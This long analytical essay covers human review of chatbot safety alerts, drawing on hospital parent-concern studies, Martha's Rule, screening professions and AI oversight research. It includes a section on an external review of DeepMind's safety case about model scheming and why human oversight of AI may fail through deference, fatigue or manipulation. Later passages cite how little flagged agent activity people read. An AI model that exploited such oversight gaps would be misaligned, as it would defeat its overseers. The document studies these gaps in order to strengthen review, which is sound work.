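Five days after the Tempe crash, an ordinary driver died in Mountain View, California, when his Tesla steered into a barrier with its driver-assistance system on. The board concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. In both cases, the car had handled most of the journey without help, and the person had turned to another activity. Two crashes are too few to establish whether trained drivers supervise automation better than untrained ones.

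### What a parent's worry predicts in hospital

Better evidence about parents' judgement comes from a children's emergency department in Melbourne. Staff there asked the accompanying adult, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" each time they checked the child's vital signs after the first assessment. Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, having first published them in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. The data covered 26 months and more than 24,000 children. For most of the children, a parent or other carer answered the question several times.

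Children whose carers reported concern were more likely than other children to go on to intensive care (6.9% against 1.8%) and to need mechanical ventilation (1.1% against 0.2%). In about 19% of cases that involved both carer concern and abnormal vital signs, the concern came first, typically by more than seven hours.

Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal on a website for children's doctors, adds the counts needed to calculate the carers' accuracy. In 24,239 visits with a recorded answer, 4,721 carers expressed concern at least once. If the percentages above apply to those groups, the outcomes were roughly as follows.

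| | Child went to intensive care | Child did not |
|---|---|---|
| Carer was worried | about 326 | about 4,395 |
| Carer was not worried | about 351 | about 19,167 |

In the terms used for chatbot alerts, the carers had a hit rate of about 48%, missing roughly half of the children who later needed intensive care, and a false-alarm rate of about 19%. Of the carers who were worried, 93% had a child who did not need intensive care. A hospital would do badly if it relied on carers' worry alone, but the worry is useful as one signal among several, because children whose carers were worried were nearly four times as likely to need intensive care as children whose carers were not.

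Part of that increase reflects things that staff could already see, since worried carers tended to have children with abnormal vital signs or a more urgent initial assessment. The odds of intensive care were about four times as high when a carer was worried, and 1.72 times as high after the researchers adjusted for such differences. Mills and colleagues report that this association was still stronger than for any single abnormal vital sign, whereas Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat* claims only that worry was "as strongly associated" with serious illness.

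The reference judgement isn't perfect either. Doctors decided which children went to intensive care, and some may have been quicker to admit a child whose parent was worried. Staff also recorded an answer in only a third of eligible visits, and they may have asked more often when a child looked ill.

Mills and colleagues write that under 5% of caregivers reported concern, but Don't Forget the Bubbles reports that 4.7% of answers expressed concern. Staff asked repeatedly, so the share of caregivers who expressed concern at some point was higher, at 19.5%. The false-alarm rate looks far lower per answer than per child, and a chatbot's false-alarm rate can likewise look far lower per message than per account.

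These parents were sitting beside a child who might be visibly limp, pale or short of breath. A parent's sense that a teenager is becoming suicidal may be more or less accurate than their judgment was, and the Melbourne figures can't show which. They do show that untrained people can add information to a professional assessment when someone asks them a specific question.

### Martha's Rule

In England, Martha's Rule lets patients, families and staff call for an urgent expert review by a different team if they believe that a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis at King's College Hospital in London after staff failed to listen to her family's concerns. According to the BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England after hundreds of lives saved*, a coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived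 if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) records 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. The table shows how many were about a patient whose condition was rapidly getting worse (acute deterioration).

| Who called | Calls | Concerned acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
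| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Staff calls were about twice as likely as family calls to concern acute deterioration. But families made five times as many calls, so they identified more than twice as many cases. If a hospital accepted only staff calls, a larger share of its calls would concern acute deterioration, but it would miss most of the cases.

Of the 9,145 calls that did not concern acute deterioration, 37% raised another clinical problem, such as delayed medication or tests, and another 37% concerned communication. Many of these calls were useful, so counting them all as false alarms would understate families' accuracy.

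Hospitals also use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature to identify patients who are getting worse. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score would not have triggered a review. More than two-thirds of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment, so families, patients and staff were noticing problems that the routine measurements had missed.

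According to the BBC's headline, the scheme has saved hundreds of lives. NHS England reports 574 calls after which patients moved to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care, but nobody can tell how many of those patients would have died without the call. NHS England also can't count the worried families who did not call, so the scheme's hit rate is unknown.

The workload has stayed manageable. Hospitals received 1,180 calls in March 2026, and the country has about 1.5 million admissions a month, so there was less than one call per 1,000 admissions, although the scheme did not yet cover every ward. The number could be low because most families were satisfied, or because many did not know about the scheme or felt unable to use it. The Melbourne hospital avoided that uncertainty by having staff ask every time.

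*The role of healthcare providers and caregivers in monitoring critically ill children*, a study from a hospital in southern Malawi, warns that relying too heavily on caregivers can harm patients, because people with little medical knowledge may be slow to report breathing trouble or convulsions. It recommends that staff and caregivers share responsibility for monitoring.

Under Martha's Rule, a parent who notices something worrying in hospital can alert clinicians, who can examine the child and start treatment. Chatbot alerts go in the opposite direction, from the company to a parent, who must work out what to do next. OpenAI and Meta include advice or helpline details, but a parent who is unsure about an alert has no on-call clinical team that has seen the evidence.

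### Experts who reviewed an AI system

Expert reviewers of AI can lack information and power too. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined that argument.

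Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or four months of one person's work in total. Their expertise included safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. To avoid influencing one another, they read the case and noted their concerns separately before comparing notes. They tried to show that the model was not safe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own conclusion.

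DeepMind's argument had two steps:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans.
- Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

The first step depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar supervision would have to be just as skilled to succeed.

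Barrett and colleagues consider this reliance on human oversight unjustified. The safety case did not specify who would check the model's work or how. An AI system can also work faster than an employee and produce more than people can realistically review, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. The people checking it may defer to it, tire of alerts, run out of time or be manipulated by what it writes. The reviewers found no formal analysis or worked examples to support the comparison with employees and called it an intuitive analogy.

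They also gave two examples of serious damage that occurred without stealth and despite ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

These examples weaken DeepMind's premise but don't refute it. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage that people might detect and stop. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion if nobody is hurt. CrowdStrike's update met that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, so one approved change can do severe damage before anyone reacts.

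The reviewers' objection rests on argument. They did not test how many harmful actions DeepMind's staff would catch, and could not have done so from published documents. They had little contact with the company beyond an early clarification and a chance for it to comment on their draft. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release, and they had no power to delay the release.

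### The settings compared

The table compares these settings on six points. The entries describe typical arrangements, which differ between countries and employers.

| Setting | Selection and licensing | Limits on hours or load | Second reader | Planted cases | Feedback on errors | Power to stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, England | Qualified readers with a minimum caseload | Protected reading time | Always, with arbitration | Separate test sets | Biopsies, later cancers, yearly comparison with peers | Can recall a woman for tests |
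| Baggage screening | Official training and certification | In the EU, normally 20 minutes at the screen | Colleague searches suspicious bags | Yes, in live images | Immediate for planted threats | Can hold a bag or passenger |
| Air traffic control | Licence, medical, approval for the position | In Britain, two hours before a break | Colleague at some positions, automatic warnings | Simulator exercises | Recorded incidents and investigations | Can redirect aircraft |
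| Lifeguards | Certificate | Rotation between posts | Sometimes | Drills at some pools | Quick if someone notices | Can clear the pool |
| Safety drivers | Driving licence and company training | Set by the company | Sometimes | Varies | Recordings, if managers check them | Can brake or steer |
| Ordinary drivers | Driving licence | None specific to supervision | Rarely | None | Near misses and crashes | Can brake or steer |
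| Parents with breathing monitors | None | None | Perhaps another parent | None | Usually immediate | Can help the baby |
| Families under Martha's Rule | None | None | Clinical team | None | The team's findings | Can trigger a review |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | Relevant expertise, no licence | About a day a week | Six reviewers | None | The developer's comments | None |
| Contract raters of AI | Set by the employer | Often a quota | Sometimes several raters | Varies | Seldom hear what happened to the user | Can score or escalate |
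| Parents with chatbot alerts | None | None | Often a company reviewer before them | None | Uncertain, from the child's later behaviour | Can change settings or seek help |

The three expert systems all control who does the job and how errors are found. Parents who receive chatbot alerts have neither safeguard, and contract raters have them only if an employer chooses to provide them. No setting has every protection, though, and those it has may fail in practice, as the covert airport tests showed.

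### Which features transfer to AI review

Double reading with arbitration could work for the staff who review flagged conversations. In the earlier example, the weaker reviewer caught 80% of the 135 real alerts and wrongly escalated 20% of the 999 false ones. Suppose two such reviewers read every alert separately, and a third, equally accurate reviewer decides when they disagree.

| | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Hours a week |
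|---|---|---|---|
| One weaker reviewer per alert | 108 | 200 | 113 |
| Two weaker reviewers and an arbitrator | 121 | 104 | 263 |
| One better reviewer per alert | 122 | 50 | 113 |

Arbitration raises the hit rate to almost 90% and halves the false alarms. This meets the earlier target of at least 120 real alerts and at most 120 false ones, which a single weaker reviewer missed. But it takes about seven full-time reviewers instead of three, and a single reading by a better reviewer would do as well on real alerts and raise fewer false alarms. A company that can train or select better reviewers should probably do so before paying for double reading.

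The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If an ambiguous short story misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others, so the real gain would be smaller. It would shrink further if the second reviewer could see the first one's decision.

Time is another obstacle. English breast screening aims to give women their results within two weeks, which leaves time for arbitration, whereas OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour. A company could send alerts for the most urgent cases after a single review and use a second reviewer for the rest, or for cases the first reviewer wants to dismiss.

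Limits on workload are easier to carry over, because they depend on the reviewer's job, not on what the reviewer is looking for. Even if psychiatrists disagree about what counts as harm, a company can keep spare capacity, avoid giving one person several queues, and check whether reviewers are still reading. But it can't delay a teenager's messages the way air traffic managers delay flights, so it needs enough reviewers for busy evenings.

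Minimum caseloads could help moderators and contract raters but not parents. A parent might receive one alert in two years, which is too few to learn from. Even for professionals, a high caseload is useful practice only if they find out when they were wrong.

Feedback is the hardest feature to copy. A biopsy usually establishes whether a recalled woman has cancer. Missed cancers take longer to emerge, and the MASAI researchers waited two years to count them. But health services can link a later diagnosis to the original images so that readers can look at them again. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* makes reviewing these cancers part of the readers' job.

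A chatbot company often has no outcome data to link to its reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer dismisses an alert and the teenager harms themselves a month later, the company may never hear about it. If the reviewer sends an alert and no harm follows, the parent may have prevented it. Pathologists can examine tissue, but the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study barely agreed on how harmful the same chatbot replies were. Even rigorous training could therefore teach reviewers only to reproduce one expert's opinion.

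Planted cases avoid part of this problem, but they work best for dangers that experts can define clearly. Like a gun in a suitcase, an explicit suicide plan is easier to define than a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot. Good results on planted suicide plans would not show that reviewers can recognise that kind of dependence.

Licensing and limits on hours make little sense for parents, but the hospital schemes suggest two features that would make sense. One is to ask parents a specific question, such as whether the teenager has changed recently, instead of expecting them to volunteer what they know. The other is to let a worried parent reach someone with clinical training who can see enough of the evidence to help. The Melbourne carers missed about half of the children who later needed intensive care, so a parent's reassurance should not be enough to close a case that already looks serious.

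## Designing the review and testing whether it works

A company that wants to adapt review methods from hospitals and airports has to put the steps in the right order, because each step limits which cases reach the next. Lay reviewers see only the cases that the software sends them, and once they close a case, an expert can't help with it.

### What the software sends to a person

Automatic screening comes first because people can't read everything, and because it raises the proportion of dangerous cases among those they do read. The designer then decides which of the software's verdicts a person will check. A common rule is to send people the cases the software is unsure about, but the number of these cases can depend on technical details that people rarely think of as safety decisions.

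Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She compared eight set-ups, which differed, for example, in whether the instructions included worked examples or asked the model to reason step by step. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. She then applied the same hypothetical rule to all eight, under which any answer with a score below 0.99 would go to a person. The rule flagged 36% of answers in the default set-up, at most 41% in any set-up, and 0.9% when the model reasoned step by step.

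In the default set-up, the answers that the rule did not send for review were 84% accurate, compared with 70% for all answers, so the rule sent many errors to reviewers. With step-by-step reasoning, both figures were about 69%. The model was not necessarily more confident in that set-up, because the software may have read the confidence score before the model reached its final answer. A company could make the same mistake without noticing, and its reviewers would see an almost empty queue. After every change to a model or its instructions, the company should therefore check how many cases reach reviewers and whether they are still the ones that need review.

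Routing cases to people based on the AI's confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Human-AI Complementarity*, in which an AI system and people recruited online checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

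In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks, including detecting deception, and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could have gained at most 8.9 percentage points.

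### What the reviewer is asked and shown

A lay reviewer should get a narrow question about something they can know. "Has she stopped seeing her friends in the past few weeks?" is a better question for a parent than "Is she at risk of suicide?", because they can answer it from observation. The Melbourne hospital asked carers a similarly simple question. A contract moderator could answer "Does the user mention a method, a time or a place?", and a colleague could check the answer. Parents and moderators both need a "can't tell" option, or they will guess.

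Parents and moderators both need the time and context, which were missing from the ChatGPT alerts in Common Sense Media's test. They also need to see any earlier pattern, which helps them recognise slow deterioration. Participants in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* suggested adding a risk level and how often a behaviour had recurred. Parents can get this information as a summary, which protects some of the teenager's privacy, but a moderator should be able to open the original text.

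### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two lay reviewers each have a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and judge every case independently. If one flag is enough, they both miss 9% of dangerous cases (0.3 × 0.3), so their combined hit rate is 91%. But they both clear only 81% of harmless cases (0.9 × 0.9), so the false-alarm rate rises to 19%. If both must flag a case, the hit rate falls to 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and the false-alarm rate to 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

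The table applies these rules to the 1,134 weekly alerts in the earlier example, of which 135 are real. The last row adds an expert with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, who decides only when the two disagree.

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 95 | 100 |
| Either may flag | 91% | 19% | 123 | 190 |
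| Both must flag | 49% | 1% | 66 | 10 |
| Both flag, or the expert decides | 87% | 2% | 117 | 19 |

Letting either reviewer flag a case makes sense when a flag only leads to a closer look. Requiring both to flag it makes more sense when a mistaken step could do harm, such as closing an account. The arrangement with an expert keeps most of the hits and few of the false alarms, and the expert reads about 237 cases a week instead of 1,134.

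Like the earlier double-reading example, these results assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose half the dangerous cases are obvious and every reviewer catches them, while the other half look like fiction or jokes and each reviewer catches 40% of them. Each reviewer still has a hit rate of 70%, but together they miss 36% of the disguised cases, so the "either" rule catches 82% of dangerous cases instead of 91%. Among the 135 real alerts, the pair misses 24 instead of 12.

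The reviewers in this example never spoke to each other, but their errors overlapped because some cases were hard for everyone. Identical training or a shared AI summary would increase the overlap, and if the reviewers made exactly the same errors, the second would add nothing.

AI reviewers share errors too. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed with one another but disagreed with the human coders on 191 of 1,199 questions. Errors overlap less between different systems. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a test in which several AI models and two commercial tools looked for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers pool their findings.

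In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A moderator who reads only a software summary could easily miss such an omission, and so could a second moderator who reads the same summary.

### When an expert takes over and who can stop the system

A case should go to an expert reviewer when lay reviewers disagree or can't decide, when the question requires clinical knowledge, or when the person who would receive the alert may be the source of the danger. Fixed rules for referral are safer than relying on reviewers to refer cases they feel unsure about, because people often don't realise they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw work by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although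 their success at finding defects varied widely.

The more disruptive it is to stop something, the more authority it should require. A lay reviewer should be able to pause an AI agent's action without permission, because a manager can let it resume a few minutes later. Switching off a feature for all users is a bigger decision, so every shift needs a named person with the authority to make it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend a similar gradation for AI agents in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. Software could carry out low-risk actions by itself, a person would confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. Yorke notes that the EU AI Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use under certain risk conditions.

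Ending a chatbot conversation with a teenager in crisis could leave them alone, so a reviewer might instead switch the chatbot to a restricted mode that offers a helpline and encourages the teenager to contact someone nearby.

The last design decision is what happens if nobody responds. An AI agent can safely wait for a person's approval before deleting files, but waiting is dangerous when a teenager is at risk. If a reviewer hasn't opened an urgent case after, say, 15 minutes, the system should pass it to another reviewer. If a parent hasn't confirmed reading an urgent alert, someone should phone them, then try a second adult, and finally contact emergency services if the threat to life is imminent.

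If each of three contacts has a 60% chance of responding in time, the chance that at least one does is about 94% (1 − 0.4³). This assumes that the contacts respond independently of each other, but at three in the morning all three may be asleep. At least one contact should therefore be a staffed service.

### Which aids help lay reviewers

AI assistance doesn't always make a reviewer more accurate. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A company should therefore have evidence that each aid improves accuracy before adding it.

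Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's is a well-supported aid. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), this and similar ways of interrupting automatic acceptance reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions. But three such methods failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, which resembles judging a teenager's risk more than most tasks do. People may also resist the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which participants found the most effective methods frustrating and cumbersome.

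Even if judging first doesn't change the final decision, it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought without the AI, which the company can later compare with the AI's verdict. In Dong and colleagues' study, this record also showed that experts often noticed an error without revising their scores.

Reviewers can also see the AI's evidence without its conclusion. Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of the AI's output for the sentences where it was least confident. When raters saw only search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. It did not fall on sentences the AI had judged incorrectly (64%, compared with 62% without help). When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they too often followed the AI when it was wrong. The combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3% with the evidence-only version.

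A moderator could similarly see the three passages the software flagged, without the label "low risk". This might help less than it did in Jain and colleagues' study, because it is easier to judge from quotations whether a sentence is true than whether a teenager is in danger.

Another option is to have the AI argue both sides. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the German law that each post broke. Some saw one suggested law with a reason, some saw arguments for and against several laws, and some had no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both sides chose the correct law more often than those who saw one suggestion. People who saw one suggestion decided faster when it was right, but they wrote no better explanations than people without help.

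In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific topics and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for either the right or the wrong answer.

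| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific topics, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific topics, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The risk of one-sided advice may be the clearer lesson. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when a single adviser argued for a wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% of their final answers were right.

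Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate and found no improvement, perhaps because their raters could already look up the facts. All three studies used questions with a known answer, and none tested whether a debate would help someone decide if a teenager's ambiguous message is a joke.

Combining several people's independent votes after a debate worked better than relying on one person. In Carro and colleagues' study, the accuracy of group votes rose from 43% to 63%, and from 46% to 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy (63% before, 62% after). This favours collecting moderators' judgements separately and counting them over having moderators talk until they agree.

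A single AI-written critique could also undermine that independence. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean that the critique was helpful or that everyone had adopted the AI's opinion.

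The evidence for short training with feedback is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters' accuracy rose from 75% to 83% as the same pool gained experience, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to training, and better raters may have been more likely to return. Seeing the AI's evidence no longer helped the practised raters, and seeing its verdicts with confidence scores made them less accurate. A company that trains its reviewers should therefore retest its AI aids after the training.

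Feedback on mostly harmless cases can make reviewers more reluctant to flag anything, so it would probably be better to give them practice sets with many dangerous cases and a clear explanation of each answer than to rely on feedback on ordinary work alone.

The case for rotating reviewers between tasks comes mainly from jobs such as baggage screening. Rotation, like fixed breaks, probably helps reviewers more when they watch AI agents live than when they read stored conversations at their own pace.

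Better presentation alone may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that asked only whether reviewers liked the display would not have learned that their accuracy had barely changed.

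### How much parents should be told

Parents and experts disagree most about what should happen after a reviewer confirms that a conversation is worrying. In Yu and colleagues' study, the experts would generally alert parents only in a crisis, and one called involving parents "the last option". Many parents wanted broader alerts. One wanted to hear about "even the most minor conversation", and some wanted to set the threshold themselves.

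Parents argue that they should be told about concerning remarks because they are responsible for the child, are nearby, and can act before a problem becomes a crisis. They can also judge whether a remark fits what they have seen at home, but only if they hear about it. Alerting parents only after an explicit suicidal statement would miss a teenager like Leo, who became steadily more isolated without ever making one.

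The experts argued that teenagers who feel watched may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one without alerts. They also argued that teenagers need some privacy to work out what they think and to learn to seek help themselves. And they doubted that every parent would help. Some overreact or don't know how to respond, and a conversation about sexuality or gender could put a teenager at risk if it reached a hostile parent.

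Part of the disagreement depends on how many teenagers would stop confiding in the chatbot. Suppose crisis-only alerts reach parents in 72% of dangerous cases, and broader alerts would reach them in 90% if teenagers wrote as openly as before. If more than 20% of the teenagers in danger stopped confiding, the broader alerts would reach fewer parents than the crisis-only ones (90% × 80% = 72%). Yu and colleagues could not estimate that share because they interviewed parents and experts about alerts, but no teenagers.

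Alerting a parent can endanger a child who is unsafe at home, however accurate the detection is. If a girl tells a chatbot that her father hits her, the case should go to an expert reviewer who can refer it to child protection services, and her father should not get an automatic alert. But many teenagers in unsafe homes never mention it, so this exception will protect only some of them. Families could also name a second trusted adult in advance, although an abusive parent might choose someone who would take the parent's side.

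The experts seem to have the stronger case on automatic alerts, and the parents on how to handle conversations that don't trigger one. For loneliness, bullying or a sexual role-play, the chatbot could offer resources and encourage the teenager to tell an adult. One expert in the study suggested this for bullying, because parents can raise it with the school. Parents could also receive occasional general summaries if the teenager knows about them from the start. Many parents would still find this too little, and they might be right if their teenager hides serious trouble.

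### Testing with planted cases

A company can meet every item on an oversight checklist and still have reviewers who catch no errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of possible checklist items, such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer knows about people's tendency to trust AI too much. The alternative is to measure whether reviewers catch errors, which takes more expertise.

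Planted cases can test whether the review works, provided experts write them and agree on the answers beforehand. The set should include disguised dangers as well as obvious ones, and cases where the software's label is wrong. It also needs harmless cases that look alarming, such as a short story about suicide, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that the company uses planted cases but not which ones they are, and the system must stop any resulting alert from reaching a real family.

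Suppose reviewers catch 22 of 50 planted dangerous cases, a hit rate of 44%. With so few cases, luck could easily have raised or lowered the result. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests, runs from about 31% to 58%. An approximate formula for the margin on either side is

margin = 1.96 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

where *p* is the measured hit rate and *n* the number of planted dangerous cases. For 400 cases and the same hit rate, the margin is about 5 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Even a perfect score on 50 cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%.

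The reviewers in the earlier example spend 113 hours a week on alerts. Adding fifty planted cases a week would take them about five more hours and produce 400 cases in eight weeks, which is enough to assess the team but not each member. If four reviewers judge 100 cases each, the margin of error for each person is about 10 percentage points, so a manager shouldn't discipline someone for scoring 40% when a colleague scored 48%.

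The company should also compare results by hour and by workload, since the average can be good even when reviewers do poorly on the night shift. Splitting 400 cases into eight combinations of hour and workload leaves 50 in each, enough to detect only large differences. The company should instead choose one or two comparisons beforehand, such as the first and last hours of a shift. With 200 cases in each group, a difference of about 10 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

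Some planted cases must enter the system before the automatic screen. In the earlier example, the screen lets through nearly 99,000 accounts, 15 of them dangerous. Someone who read a random 1,000 of those would probably find none of the 15 and might wrongly conclude that the screen misses nothing. Planting invented accounts that go through the whole system can reveal such misses, and time records at each stage can show where a case got lost.

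Planted cases have the same limits as the weapon images that airports insert into X-rays. They make dangerous cases more common among those reviewed, so the measured hit rate applies only while planting continues. Reviewers may also learn to recognise invented cases if the writers reuse names, phrases or plots.

### Comparison with the AI alone and with no review

A hit rate doesn't show whether the reviewers improve the outcome. To find out, the company should compare results on the same cases from the software alone, from people who can't see its verdict, and from people and software together. In the earlier example, using the software alone would mean sending parents all 1,134 alerts.

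Withholding review in a test with real users could endanger someone. The company can avoid this by using planted or stored cases. It can also record what the software alone would have done with each live case.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to isolate the effect of reviewers. The researchers had AI agents carry out complete social science studies. Critical failures occurred in 72% of the studies when the agents worked without human approval, and in 16% when a person had to approve the work at three points. But the second arrangement also replaced AI-written code with fixed, tested procedures. A smaller follow-up suggested that the people and the fixed code both helped. The researchers did not measure how long people spent on each approval.

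The comparison should include the amount of review needed, since two systems with similar accuracy may need different numbers of staff. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

### Signs that a review exists only on paper

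Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an organisation can keep people in the loop in name only, without the time, evidence or authority to do the job. Human review of only a small share of cases can be a sign of this, but it isn't proof. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's software flags roughly 100,000 records of its internal AI agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them after other software filters and summarises the flagged records. Fifty could be enough if the filtering software reliably picks out the worst cases, but we can't tell from the number alone whether it does.

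Any of the following findings should make a company, auditor or regulator doubt that a review works:

- Reviewers approve nearly everything, including planted errors.
- They spend seconds on cases that take minutes to read, or as long on short cases as on long ones.
- They see only the AI's summary or verdict and can't open the original material.
- Nobody on duty can stop the system, or permission to stop it takes longer than the harm.
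- The system treats silence as approval, or an urgent alert expires when nobody answers.
- Reviewers' objections are on record, but none has ever changed an outcome.
- The company can report how many cases people reviewed but not how many dangerous ones they missed.
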